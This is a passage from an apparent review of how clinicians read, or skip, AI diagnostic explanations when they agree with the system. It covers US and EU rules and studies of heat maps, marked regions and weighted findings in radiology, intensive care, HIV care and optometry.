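Dr Parker and PE-TER agree on the diagnosis, since both recognise the clot. Suppose that PE-TER had also recommended close monitoring, because the clot was small, while Dr Parker chose it mainly because the patient feared bleeding. The patient then says that a stroke or another clot would be far worse than a bleed. That removes Dr Parker's reason for monitoring but not PE-TER's. If a second scan instead shows that the clot has grown, PE-TER's reason is gone and Dr Parker's remains. In either case, she needs to know what each recommendation was based on to tell whether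 the agreement still supports monitoring.

An explanation can be useful even when the doctor agrees with a correct diagnosis and has no doubts. It shows her which new facts should make her reconsider. The system's track record can't do this, because it shows only how often the system was right, not what its recommendation for this patient depends on.

Pozzi and colleagues conclude that no standard protocol could deal with every kind of disagreement. Applied to agreement, that would mean that a matching output should never automatically settle a decision. But a doctor whose system agrees with her about 70 or 85 of every 100 patients can't deliberate at length about each one, and they don't offer a way to choose which cases to examine. She might choose by the stakes, looking harder at a shared decision to withhold treatment for a clot than at a shared diagnosis of a cold.

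Pozzi and Jongsma, in *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, discuss whether doctors should tell patients about a disagreement with the system, and observe that agreement between experts probably increases patients' trust. A doctor should therefore be fairly sure that the system's agreement is worth mentioning before she tells a patient about it.

### What the law requires

US law comes close to requiring explanations for some diagnostic software, but not for software that analyzes X-rays. The condition described earlier, that a clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation, comes from the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, and the FDA's current guidance on it dates from 2026. The condition's stated purpose is to keep clinicians from relying primarily on the software's recommendation. It applies to the software as a whole, whether or not the clinician agrees with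 a particular output. It only determines which software is exempt from regulation as a medical device, and does not require doctors to read the explanation, which they have the least incentive to do when the recommendation matches their own diagnosis.

Pozzi and colleagues quote a provision of the EU's AI Act under which the people overseeing a high-risk AI system must be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. This power matters mainly when they disagree with the output. The same article of the Act also requires that they can interpret the output correctly and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, which is just as relevant when they agree. The Act separately grants a right to an explanation, but only for a list of high-risk uses that leaves out most diagnostic software. The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters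 Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. Neither the US condition nor the EU provisions set a different standard for outputs that clinicians agree with, so the law leaves hospitals free to adopt the rule of disagreement or to ask for a justification every time.

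## When clinicians consult explanations and what they look for

A hospital can require doctors to justify agreeing with a diagnostic system, but the doctors still decide whether to open its explanation and how closely to read it. Researchers have studied these choices by interviewing clinicians, tracking their eye movements and asking them to think aloud. Some of the studies concern predictions or treatment advice instead of diagnoses, but in all of them, a clinician whose own view matches the output still has to decide whether to read the explanation and how closely.

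### Advice without an explanation

Jussupow and colleagues ran experiments in which physicians received advice but no explanation, and had to decide for themselves whether to believe it. The participants were 68 novices (medical students and doctors in their first year of practice) and 12 radiologists with an average of about nine years' experience. They thought aloud while diagnosing chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease, from CT scans.

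Each participant assessed three patients. For the first, they saw only the scan. For the other two, they also saw a table of lung measurements derived from the scan and a recommendation of "COPD" or "no COPD". The researchers told them the recommendations were 90% accurate, but had made them up so that one was right and the other wrong. The scan and the measurements always pointed to the correct diagnosis, so participants had the evidence to catch the error.

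In the main experiment, with 47 novices, 77% were right with the scan alone, 90% with correct advice and 55% with incorrect advice. The incorrect advice may have lowered accuracy by more than this 22-point drop, because participants who received it also had the measurements, which should have made the diagnosis easier. Of the 44 novices who noticed the incorrect advice, 36 had first reached the correct diagnosis, and at least 12 of them abandoned it. The eight who had not first reached the correct diagnosis felt that the advice confirmed their view.

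The researchers identified five patterns in how physicians dealt with the advice. The table splits confirmation into its two forms.

| Pattern | What the physician does | When the diagnosis is likely to be right |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation based on data | Reaches a diagnosis from the scan and measurements, and finds that the system agrees | When her own reading is right, as it usually was |
| Confirmation based on the advice | Starts from the system's output and builds her diagnosis around it | When the system is right |
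| Belief conformity | Weighs her faith in herself against her faith in the system, without going back to the data | When the one she trusts more is right |
| Self-justification | Rechecks only her own reasoning | When her initial diagnosis is right |
| System-justification | Looks only for reasons why the system might be right, or why it might be wrong | When the answer she is trying to support is right |
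| Active consideration | Goes back to the data and rechecks both | Usually |

Jussupow and colleagues explain the differences by what physicians monitored. Physicians monitor their own reasoning when they ask how well their diagnosis fits the evidence or how good they are at this kind of case. They monitor the system when they ask how it might have reached its output or how accurate it is. When a physician and the system disagreed, physicians who went back to the data and monitored both usually chose correctly. Those who monitored only one tended to find the support they were looking for.

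When the system agreed with them, physicians did little of either. One participant looked at the scan, noted that several measurements were abnormal and said he would have diagnosed COPD anyway. After adding, "And if the artificial intelligence also says COPD... then", he glanced at one more value and settled on COPD.

Another participant received a wrong recommendation of COPD for a healthy patient. She noticed that the base of the lungs looked relatively normal and that the scan showed much less dark tissue than the previous patient's. These observations gave her enough evidence to reject COPD, but she concluded only that this patient had a milder case.

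Some physicians who disagreed with the system invented an explanation for its output. One decided that a single lung-density value had skewed the output, and another thought the scan had been displayed incorrectly. Neither was true, but physicians who explained the advice away like this were among the most confident and satisfied in the experiment. They happened to be right to reject the advice, but the same habit would have been harmful if the advice had been correct. A faithful explanation could have replaced their guesses. Physicians whose own judgment matched the output had little reason to wonder how the system had reached it.

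### A stroke system in daily use

In autumn 2017, researchers spent two days watching radiologists work at a German university hospital and interviewed 14 physicians. The radiologists had been using a system for diagnosing stroke for almost two years. It scored the extent of brain damage on a CT scan and coloured the areas it classed as damaged, so radiologists could see where the score came from. The system took too long for the urgent decision about whether a patient was having a stroke, so they usually made that decision without it and consulted it later, when they wrote the detailed report.

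How radiologists used the system depended largely on their confidence in their own diagnostic ability, which the researchers judged from the interviews and a short questionnaire. Those with low or medium confidence used the system more over time. They felt surer of a diagnosis when the system's reading matched theirs, and some cited the match to justify the diagnosis to colleagues. When the readings differed, they rechecked both and learned the system's typical mistakes, such as classifying old damage as new.

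More confident radiologists took agreement mainly as a sign that the system worked well. They recommended the system to junior colleagues but quickly dismissed it when it contradicted them. A few, mostly very confident, had almost stopped using it because they saw no benefit in being told what they already knew and its mistakes irritated them.

One assistant physician said that if nothing on the scan looked critical and the score was also reassuring, they skipped the details and quickly checked the images for anything that conflicted. This saves time, but a reassuring score was weaker evidence than it may have seemed. In clinical studies, the system raised few false alarms (its specificity was 90–95%) but detected only about half of the damage. If its errors were independent of the radiologist's, a reassuring score would roughly halve the odds of damage. A radiologist's estimate of a 10%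 chance of damage should therefore fall only to 5% or 6%.

The coloured scan is least informative when the radiologist and the system both find no damage. The system then colours nothing, so she can't tell whether it assessed the right area and judged it healthy or missed the same damage she did.

Nobody checked whether these radiologists' diagnoses were correct, so the interviews don't show which way of using the system was best. They do suggest that the radiologists who valued confirmation most were the least confident in their own judgement.

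### Opening the explanation or passing over it

For *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 HIV care providers in South Carolina, including physicians, pharmacists and social workers. The providers saw a prototype of software that predicts viral failure, in which treatment no longer suppresses the virus. The prototype presented three patients, at low, medium and high risk, and explained each prediction by listing the findings behind it.

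One participant expected to open the explanation if the software rated a patient as high-risk when they would have said moderate or low. If the two ratings matched, the participant said, "I don't know that I would click to have a better explanation." Wu and colleagues conclude that explanations feel unnecessary to clinicians when predictions align with their reasoning, but they quote only this participant saying so. The participant was also guessing how they would behave in future, based on a mock-up with placeholder risk levels.

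Other participants wanted explanations to help them decide what to do next. One said that if half of a patient's risk came from having no way to get around, they would work on that first. Another would ask social workers to help a homeless patient find housing. A clinician could use an explanation this way even if she already agrees that the risk is high. She would need to be careful, though, because changing something that influenced the prediction won't necessarily change the outcome. Mingels (2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands and also found that clinicians wanted guidance they could act on more than technical transparency.

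In the HIV study, several participants first looked for viral load and the count of CD4 cells (a type of immune cell), the two laboratory values they normally rely on. Seeing familiar values can reassure a clinician that the software is considering something sensible, but it doesn't show whether those values are correct for this patient.

The participant who would have skipped the explanation asked a question that could reveal such an error. The prototype listed injection drug use for one patient, and the participant asked when this was recorded. An outdated record can mislead the clinician and the software in the same way, and a date beside the entry might expose the problem even if nobody opened the explanation.

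Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) describe a wider range of uses in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*. They interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units about software that warns up to eight hours ahead that a patient may deteriorate. Participants saw two patients whose deterioration the software had predicted correctly. For each patient, two methods each listed the three main factors behind the prediction, and the lists didn't match.

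Four of the 14 participants commented, in the researchers' summary, that a plausible explanation can either reinforce or challenge a clinician's view. Three thought ambiguous factors could cause confusion, and one senior doctor said that information out of context was enough to make them less certain. An explanation might therefore make a clinician doubt a sound judgement even when the prediction is right.

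These findings conflict less than they seem to. The HIV clinician was talking about whether to click to open an explanation, while the Australian prototype already showed the factors on the screen. A doctor might never open an explanation that confirms her view but still find it reassuring if it is already displayed. Seven of the Australian participants wanted explanations to be simple, concise and optional. But if hospitals made them optional, clinicians might rarely see the ones that could reinforce their views.

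Rahman and colleagues suggest that senior clinicians may use AI mainly for confirmation, and pay attention to explanations mostly when the output is unexpected or gives them new information. The HIV clinician said something similar. Rahman and colleagues also argue that explanations matter most while clinicians are deciding whether to trust a system, and less once they have seen it perform well. If so, clinicians would read fewer explanations just as they became more inclined to accept the system's agreement with them.

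An explanation can also reinforce a clinician's view without helping them test it. Twelve of the 14 participants linked trust to how well the software's output or reasons matched their own thinking, and one preferred a list because it "fits with my ground truth". But both predictions in the study were correct, so the interviews can't show how a reinforcing explanation would affect a clinician when the clinician and the software are both wrong.

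### Reassurance and doubt in sepsis treatment

Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, asked 24 intensive care clinicians in the US to think aloud while choosing treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They recorded reassurance and doubt as the clinicians decided whether to change the patient's fluids, a drug that raises blood pressure, or both.

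Each clinician treated four patients from past hospital records. They had no AI advice for the first and a bare recommendation for the second. For the third, they also saw the five findings that had most influenced how the system classified the patient. For the fourth, they saw a chart that compared five possible treatments and showed how often other clinicians had chosen each one.

Four participants found it reassuring when the chart showed that their decisions were sensible. Three others worried that the chart would steer novices towards common mistakes. One participant who always kept to their own plan said the system's advice "made me feel better about that decision". But for clinicians who kept to their own plans, the advice more often caused doubt, because it tended to differ from those plans. One thought harder than usual about starting the blood-pressure drug, but kept to their plan.

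Clinicians rated the system's effect on their confidence about one point higher on a seven-point scale when they saw the list of findings than when they saw only the recommendation. But their confidence in the treatments they chose did not change significantly. They chose exactly what the system recommended about 42% of the time, with or without an explanation, compared with 33% when they saw no recommendation. Clinicians may therefore have overestimated the explanations' influence. However, the researchers always showed the explanations last. They had also chosen patients for whom the system's advice differed from common practice, so the study provides more evidence about explanations when clinicians and the system disagree than when they agree.

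Half of the clinicians accepted only some parts of a recommendation, which Sivaraman and colleagues call negotiation. One said that when they and the system agreed on the big picture, they were more willing to let it set the amount of fluid, which left them one less decision to make. Agreement on the main question can therefore lead a clinician to accept details she hasn't checked. An explanation that justified giving fluids would not show whether the amount was right.

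When clinicians disagreed with the system, they often wanted more evidence about the patient. Eleven mentioned bedside checks, such as an ultrasound scan or raising the patient's legs to see whether fluids were likely to help. One participant described using these checks specifically to settle a disagreement, though they would be just as informative when the clinician and the system agreed.

### Where clinicians look

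*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) measured how much attention clinicians pay to explanations, which interviews and comments can't show. The study took place in a simulated intensive care room, with a mannequin as the patient and a researcher playing the nurse. Nineteen physicians wearing eye-tracking glasses chose drug and fluid doses for sepsis. They then saw a safe or an unsafe recommendation, with four kinds of explanation beside it, and could revise the doses.

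Physicians fixated on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the recommendation was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Almost all of the difference came from fixations on the recommendation. They fixated on the explanations an average of 94 times when the recommendation was unsafe and 75 times when it was safe, a difference that could be due to chance. The study was too small to rule out a real effect, so it doesn't show that physicians ignored the explanations when they most needed them. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, another simulation study, also reports that physicians paid more attention to the advice when it was unsafe, but no more attention to the explanations.

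Nagendran and colleagues also asked physicians how useful they found each kind of explanation, but the ratings did not correlate with how often the physicians had looked at it. This is a good reason for caution about the interview studies, since clinicians may value an explanation they barely look at.

A physician can disagree with safe advice, because two different doses can both be safe. The eye-tracking study of melanoma described earlier did compare agreement with disagreement, and dermatologists looked less when they agreed.

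In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) recorded clicks and eye movements while 56 medical students, residents and senior physicians judged whether 24 chest X-rays showed pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). The automated advice was wrong for six of the X-rays. Half of the participants could click a button to open an evidence card that described where to look and what to look for, such as a blunted angle at the base of the lung.

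When the advice was wrong, participants with the button looked back and forth between the advice and the X-ray 8.5 times on average, compared with 6.0 times for those without it. Participants with the button also spent 0.9 seconds longer looking at the X-ray. When the advice was right, both groups looked back and forth less, and the button made less difference. This is consistent with the card helping people check evidence without wasting their time on sound advice.

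The click data are less encouraging. Han and colleagues counted a check whenever a participant zoomed in, inspected part of the image or opened the card. Their percentages imply that participants who had the button checked in only 37.5% of the cases where the advice was wrong, so they opened the card in at most 37.5% of them. They accepted the wrong advice in 43.5% of these cases, and about 70% of those acceptances involved no recorded check. Without the button, participants accepted wrong advice in 48.8% of cases, and about three-quarters of those acceptances involved no recorded check.

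Participants could look carefully at an X-ray without clicking anything, so these figures overstate how often they accepted advice blindly. Han and colleagues also did not record participants' initial diagnoses. Some who accepted wrong advice had probably already reached the same wrong answer, while others had no firm view or changed their minds. The figures show that people often leave an optional explanation unopened when they are about to make a mistake, but not how many of those mistakes were false confirmations.

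### The errors nobody looks for

Suppose the hypothetical doctor from the discussion of reliance measures follows the HIV clinician's policy and opens explanations only when she and the system disagree. She would open 25 for every 100 patients. She wouldn't open any for the seven patients she and the system both misdiagnosed, so even a perfect explanation couldn't help them.

Her policy is still a reasonable way to limit the time she spends on explanations. Suppose that reading an explanation takes 20 seconds and reveals one in five of her errors. Reading the 25 explanations for disagreements takes about eight minutes and reveals three of the 15 errors she made there, or one every three minutes. Reading the 75 explanations for agreements takes 25 minutes and reveals 1.4 of the seven shared errors, or one every 18 minutes. Finding each shared error would probably take longer in practice, because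 they are harder to spot. Whether 18 minutes is too long depends on what else she would do with the time.

The policy also gives her a misleading picture of the system. It is wrong for 17 of her 100 patients, but for 10 of the 25 (40%) whose explanations she reads, so she might come to distrust it too much. She would also see few explanations of correct diagnoses, which would make an odd one harder to recognise. If the system relied on the marker from the portable X-ray machine in many correct diagnoses, she might not find out until the marker led to a wrong one.

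Agreeing with an AI's conclusion may also make people examine its reasoning less when they do see the explanation. Park and colleagues cite earlier research that found this effect. If a hospital displayed every explanation automatically, clinicians wouldn't need to click, but they could still skim explanations for diagnoses they already believe.

### Seniority and time pressure

Experience seems to change which mistakes physicians make more than how many. In the COPD experiments, 46% of the medical students were right despite incorrect advice, compared with 65% of first-year doctors and eight of the 12 radiologists. Some novices built a diagnosis around the system's output, but the radiologists never did. Correct advice didn't make the radiologists more accurate, though. Ten of the 12 were right with it, the same number as without it. They were more likely than novices to ignore advice that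 contradicted them, including when it was right.

Part of this difference may come from when the radiologists and novices saw the advice. Eight of the 12 radiologists saw it after the other evidence, whereas the novices in the main experiment saw everything at once. Jussupow and colleagues also tested 21 novices who saw the advice last. These novices also ignored it more often than those in the main experiment, and fewer of them built their diagnoses around it. Seeing the advice last may therefore protect novices from one kind of false confirmation but make them more likely to dismiss useful advice.

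The interview studies differ on which clinicians want confirmation. Rahman and colleagues suggest that senior clinicians use AI to confirm their judgement, while juniors need explanations to learn from. At the German hospital, however, the radiologists who sought confirmation were the less confident ones. The hospital's radiologists had used their system for up to two years, which makes their account more persuasive than comments on a prototype. Only two of the 14 Australian participants raised experience as a reason for needing explanations. Confidence also differs from seniority, since one assistant physician at the German hospital had seven years' experience and did not find the system useful.

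Junior physicians can also ask a senior colleague for help. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, they referred decisions to a senior colleague more often than experienced physicians did, and unsafe advice led to more referrals than safe advice. But a junior physician who has made the same mistake as the system may see no reason to ask.

None of these researchers varied time pressure, so its effect has to be inferred from what clinicians told them. Seven of the Australian participants thought explanations could ease overload and prompt safety checks, but one doctor warned that reading a long explanation could distract clinicians from the patient. Jussupow and colleagues note that active consideration, the most reliable way of dealing with advice, takes more time and effort than a busy clinic may allow.

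One radiologist at the German hospital particularly valued the stroke system's agreement at four in the morning, after an hour's sleep. A tired doctor has good reason to want a second opinion because she is more likely to have missed something, but she is also less likely to have the energy to read the explanation and check whether the system missed it too.

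## Experiments with heat maps, marked regions and weighted findings

Reading an explanation may not improve clinicians' diagnoses. To find out whether it does, researchers have to compare clinicians who see the system's output and its explanation with clinicians who see only the output. If the comparison group has no system at all, any improvement could be due to the output rather than the explanation.

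Researchers also need to report results separately for correct and wrong output, since an average or a combined reliance score can hide opposite effects. Much of the evidence dates from before 2025 and concerns the image-reading systems of that time, but newer results are just as mixed.

### Accepting correct output more often

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, found one of the clearest gains. They gave 113 US radiologists 35 minutes to decide which of 50 chest X-rays showed a lung lesion. All of them saw the system's score for each X-ray, from 0 to 100, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heat map of the regions that most affected the score.

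Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on X-rays with and without lesions, was 79.1% with the score alone and 83.8% with the heat map.

When the system was right, radiologists with heat maps followed it 82.1% of the time, compared with 72.4% for those without. When it was wrong, radiologists with heat maps overruled it less often (50.8% of the time, compared with 57.7%), though this difference may be due to chance. The heat maps helped radiologists accept correct output, but there is no sign that they helped them catch mistakes.

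Both groups identified 90.4% of the X-rays that showed lesions, so the whole gain must have come from the X-rays without them. The published averages imply that the share of these that radiologists correctly cleared rose from about 68% to 77%. By the same calculation, the system alone cleared about 93% of them, but it found only 71.4% of the lesions. The radiologists tended to see lesions that weren't there. A radiologist unsure about a harmless shadow may have found it easier to dismiss when the heat map didn't highlight it.

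Senoner and colleagues ran the same comparison with Siemens factory workers who inspected pictures of electronic products for defects. With heat maps, workers followed correct output 98.6% of the time instead of 93.5%, and overruled wrong output 96.9% of the time instead of 86.4%. They also had a picture of a faultless product beside each image, so they could check whether a component was missing at a highlighted spot. Radiologists have no such picture of the same patient without a lesion, which is probably partly why heat maps didn't help them reject wrong output.

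*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023) tested only correct advice. Radiologists and physicians from internal and emergency medicine reviewed eight chest X-rays, each with written findings and a diagnosis that experts had verified. Some X-rays also had a mark showing where the problem was. The researchers told participants that the advice came either from an AI system or from an experienced radiologist.

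In the six cases the researchers could analyse, marks improved the accuracy of the internal and emergency physicians by 5.7%. The radiologists gained 3.4%, which could be due to chance. They were already very accurate, and the marks seemed to help them mostly on the one hard case.

The benefit may have been smaller for advice labelled as AI. In the study's statistical model, marks multiplied the odds of a right diagnosis by 2.3 when the advice was labelled as coming from a radiologist, but by only about 1.3 (2.30 × 0.57) when it was labelled as coming from an AI system. The difference could be due to chance, but it makes the study weaker evidence about AI explanations than its title suggests.

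Since all the advice was right, a physician who accepted everything without looking would have scored perfectly. The study can therefore show that marks help non-specialists see what correct advice refers to, but not whether marks would have made wrong advice equally convincing. The marks also barely changed anyone's confidence (by at most 0.1 points on a seven-point scale), whereas in the first melanoma study by Chanda and colleagues, confidence rose without a clear gain in accuracy.

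### The brain-scan study and the cost of rejecting good advice

*Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024) also included wrong advice. Its 125 participants from 10 countries looked for bleeding inside the skull on 50 head CT scans. They read every scan in three separate sessions in random order, once without AI, once with a prediction, and once with a prediction and marks on the scan. The marks reduced underreliance (rejecting the system when it is right) and improved accuracy and confidence, especially on difficult scans that showed bleeding.

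The Lancet Digital Health has since published the study. Yesil (2026), in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*, reports that the participants were 50 radiologists and 75 novices, and that the advice was right for 80% of the scans. Correct advice with marks multiplied the odds of a right diagnosis by 1.84 compared with no AI. A clinician who is right 80% of the time alone would be right about 88% of the time with such advice. But this comparison combines the effects of the advice and the marks, so the 1.84 can't be compared with Senoner and colleagues' 4.7 points.

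Underreliance caused more errors in this study than overreliance, partly because the system was right more often than it was wrong. Its predictions were correct for 40 scans and wrong for 10. A clinician who rejected 15% of the correct predictions would make six errors, as many as one who accepted 60% of the wrong predictions. A system in ordinary use should be wrong on fewer than one scan in five, which would further increase the share of errors caused by underreliance.

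If a system is usually right, an explanation has many more chances to help clinicians keep or accept a correct diagnosis than to help them reject a wrong one. This is a good argument for judging explanations by how well they support confirmation. In *Calibrating Reliance* (2026), over 300 medical professionals made their own diagnoses before seeing AI advice. They underused the advice more often than they overused it, and their accuracy rose by only two percentage points on average.

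### Explanations that made little difference

Jin, Fatehi and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, recruited 35 Canadian neurosurgeons in 2021 and 2022. The surgeons judged from MRI scans whether brain tumours were of the most aggressive grade or a lower one. For each of 25 scans, a surgeon gave an initial judgement, could revise it after seeing the system's prediction, and could revise it again after seeing a heat map. The surgeons' average accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% with the heat map, though the last increase could easily be due to chance.

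The heat maps had little room to improve the surgeons' accuracy. The system was right about 22 of the 25 scans, and the surgeons were already about as accurate as the system once they had seen its predictions. To do much better, they would have had to recognise its three mistakes.

The heat maps weren't a dependable guide to those mistakes. Surgeons rated how well each map matched their own judgement, from 0 to 10. Jin and colleagues published four examples. The maps for two correct predictions scored 7.3 and 3.1 on average, and the maps for two wrong ones scored 4.1 and 6.7. A surgeon who accepted only the predictions with convincing maps would have rejected one of the correct ones and accepted one of the wrong ones. (The researchers do question the official diagnosis for the scan that scored 6.7, so that prediction may not have been wrong.)

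Jin and colleagues chose their heat-map method, SmoothGrad, from 16 candidates because it reflected the system's workings most faithfully, so unfaithful maps are probably not the main reason the method failed to help. The researchers thought it failed because the maps contained no named clinical features and no reasons that a surgeon could check.

Surgeons who saw the prediction changed their judgement only when it differed from their own. When they agreed with the system, they therefore kept their diagnosis whether it was right or wrong.

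In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) tested a richer explanation, which showed matching parts of training images, as ProtoPNet does. Nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar estimated fetal age from ultrasound images. Their average error was 23.5 days alone, 15.7 days with the system's estimate, and 14.3 days with both the estimate and the explanation. With only 10 participants, the improvement from adding the explanation could easily be chance. The system's own average error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better by copying its estimates.

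The explanations affected participants very differently, which the averages don't show. One participant agreed with the system 49% of the time without explanations and 98% with them, while another's agreement fell from 97% to 69%. The researchers found nothing in participants' age, experience or earlier opinions of AI that predicted who would benefit. However, participants who afterwards called the explanations helpful tended to be those whose estimates had improved.

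By contrast, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) found that doctors' ratings of the explanations didn't predict how closely they followed the explained advice. The 86 intensive care doctors in the experiment prescribed fluids and a blood-pressure drug for patients from past records. A recommended dose shifted their fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 millilitres an hour from what doctors chose without advice. When the recommendation came with a list of weighted findings, the shift was 85 millilitres an hour.

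The weighted findings did not increase the recommendation's influence on doctors, but the study can't show whether they improved the prescriptions, because nobody knows the right dose for these patients. It also can't show whether they helped doctors confirm their decisions, because it measured only changes in dose, and a doctor who already planned to give the recommended dose had nothing to change.

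A larger experiment had a worse result for clinicians. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in Nature Medicine in August 2026) tested 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. Some saw only a prediction and its confidence, while others also saw similar images, a heat map or a language model's written explanation.

According to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026), every type of explanation made lay people more accurate, largely because they deferred to the AI. Physicians were less likely than lay people to follow the AI when it was wrong, and they performed best when they saw its prediction without an explanation. If explanations work mainly by making people defer, they will help people who are less accurate than the system and do little for those who are about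 as accurate. That would also fit the larger gain for non-specialists in the 2023 X-ray study.

### How marks can make clinicians doubt a correct diagnosis

An explanation can also do harm when the system is right. In *Diagnostic decisions of specialist optometrists exposed to ambiguous deep-learning outputs*, Carmichael, Costanza and colleagues (2024) asked 30 optometrists at Moorfields Eye Hospital to diagnose 30 patients with suspected retinal disease, choosing from ten possible diagnoses. For ten patients, the optometrists had no AI. For another ten, they saw the system's probability for each diagnosis. For the remaining ten, they also saw coloured regions on the retinal scan marking features such as fluid. The researchers matched the three sets of patients by diagnosis and difficulty.

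The table shows how many of the optometrists' diagnoses were right.

| | No AI | System's diagnosis | Diagnosis and marked regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 242 of 300 (81%) | 224 of 300 (75%) | 204 of 300 (68%) |
| System right | | 199 of 210 (95%) | 174 of 210 (83%) |
| System wrong | | 25 of 90 (28%) | 30 of 90 (33%) |

Carmichael and colleagues deliberately chose many patients for whom the system was wrong or undecided, so the drop from 81% to 75% doesn't mean that the system would do harm in ordinary use. The last two columns show that optometrists made 25 fewer correct diagnoses with the marked regions than without them when the system was right, and five more when it was wrong, though the five could be chance. They gave the same wrong diagnosis as the system 58 times without marks and 53 times with them.

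Two patients account for 16 of the 25 lost diagnoses. One had a normal retina, according to both the system and the examining ophthalmologist. But the marks included small areas of epiretinal membrane, a thin layer of scar tissue on the retina, and seven of the 30 optometrists diagnosed that instead. On the matched scan without marks, which showed very similar bright areas, 29 of the 30 called the retina normal.

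The other patient had dry macular degeneration, a gradual wasting of the central retina. The marks showed possible pockets of fluid. Fluid suggests the wet form of the disease, in which abnormal blood vessels leak. Eleven optometrists diagnosed the wet form. On the matched scan without marks, 29 of 30 gave the right diagnosis.

In both cases, nearly every optometrist also diagnosed the matched patient correctly without AI (28 and 29 of 30). Most of those who were wrong when shown the marks would therefore probably have started with the correct diagnosis, which the system also gave. This is the best evidence in these experiments that an explanation can lead clinicians to abandon a correct diagnosis even when the system agrees with it.

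To see why this happens, suppose an optometrist looks at a scan and puts the chance of a membrane at 5%, then notices that the system has coloured a small patch. If the system colours such patches in 90% of eyes with a membrane and 30% of eyes without one, she should raise her estimate to 14%. But if she assumes the second figure is only 3%, she will raise it to 61% and change her diagnosis. The screen doesn't show her how often the system marks eyes without a membrane, so she has to guess.

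The optometrist also can't see how much each marked region affected the diagnosis. At Moorfields, one algorithm marked the regions and another used them to reach a diagnosis. The second algorithm had therefore already used the patch of membrane in reaching the answer "normal". The marks accurately showed what the system used, but they didn't show that it had given this patch little weight. An optometrist who overrules the system because of the patch is relying on its marks while rejecting the diagnosis it based on them. The optometrists reported more trust in the system when they saw marks, but they agreed with its correct diagnoses less often.

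Each patient in the study appeared in only one format, so some of the difference between formats may come from the patients. The diagnosis treated as correct was one ophthalmologist's, and the researchers acknowledge that it may sometimes have been wrong. The ophthalmologist could have failed to record a tiny membrane, for example. If so, some of the seven optometrists had noticed something real, even if it didn't matter much to the patient.

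An odd explanation can raise doubt too. Some of the intensive care doctors said the listed findings did not seem physiologically plausible. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that explanations lowered some participants' trust because the system's comparisons didn't match how they estimated a fetus's age by eye. In both cases, the clinician may be right to trust the system less, but, as with the marker on the portable X-ray, that is no reason to doubt a diagnosis that her own evidence supports.

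Heat maps made radiologists accept correct output more often, while marked regions made optometrists accept it less often. This may be because the two explanations contained different information. Senoner and colleagues' heat maps concerned one question, whether there was a lesion, and showed the regions on which the system based its answer. The marks on the retinal scans named features that could belong to several diseases, including ones the system had ruled out.

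Evidence for another disease can help a clinician reconsider a mistake she shares with the system, but it also made the optometrists abandon correct diagnoses. Suppose the invented doctor from the discussion of reliance measures lost correct diagnoses at the optometrists' rate, about 12 percentage points. She shares 68 correct diagnoses with the system per 100 patients, so she would lose about eight of them. She shares only seven wrong ones, so even if the marks helped her catch all seven, she would end up slightly worse off.

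The calculation probably overstates the harm the marks would do in a clinic, because the optometrists had to give a final answer on the spot. A doctor in a clinic could respond to the marks by repeating the scan or asking a colleague, and might then return to the right diagnosis after a delay and perhaps an unnecessary test.

### Whether explanations expose wrong output

Heat maps helped radiologists resist wrong advice in a 2026 mammography study by Filippo Pesapane and colleagues in Milan. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six breast radiologists read 200 examinations first alone, then with a system's recommendation, and finally with the recommendation and a Grad-CAM heat map, with at least a month between readings. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the recommendations by one category on a scale like BI-RADS, which made them wrong but still plausible.

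For half of the altered cases, the radiologists saw the system's recommendation before they decided. They followed the wrong advice in 65 of 180 readings without heat maps (36%) and 32 of 180 with them (18%). For the other half, they decided first and then saw the recommendation. They gave up a correct answer for the system's wrong one in 61 of 180 readings without heat maps (34%) and 31 of 180 with them (17%).

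These effects are large, but the radiologists always saw the heat maps last, when they were reading the same examinations for the third time. By then they may have learned the cases or become wary of the system. The way the researchers created the errors may also have made them easier to catch. If the heat maps still reflected the system's original output, they didn't match the altered recommendations. A radiologist who saw a recommendation of "suspicious" beside a nearly blank map would have had a clue that she wouldn't get from a real error, where the map would match the recommendation.

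The study also can't show whether heat maps helped when the advice was correct. On the unaltered cases, accuracy was 86.2% when the radiologists worked alone and 90.1% when they had advice and heat maps, but that comparison again doesn't separate the effect of the heat maps from the effect of the advice.

An earlier mammography study, *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023), had less encouraging results. Across its two experiments, 92 radiologists each rated both breasts on 15 mammograms. The researchers made eight of the 30 AI suggestions wrong. In one experiment, they randomly assigned radiologists to see the suggestions alone, with a heat map, or with a heat map and numerical attributes of the case, such as the shape and density of a mass. Radiologists tended to follow the suggestions, right or wrong, whichever explanations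 they had.

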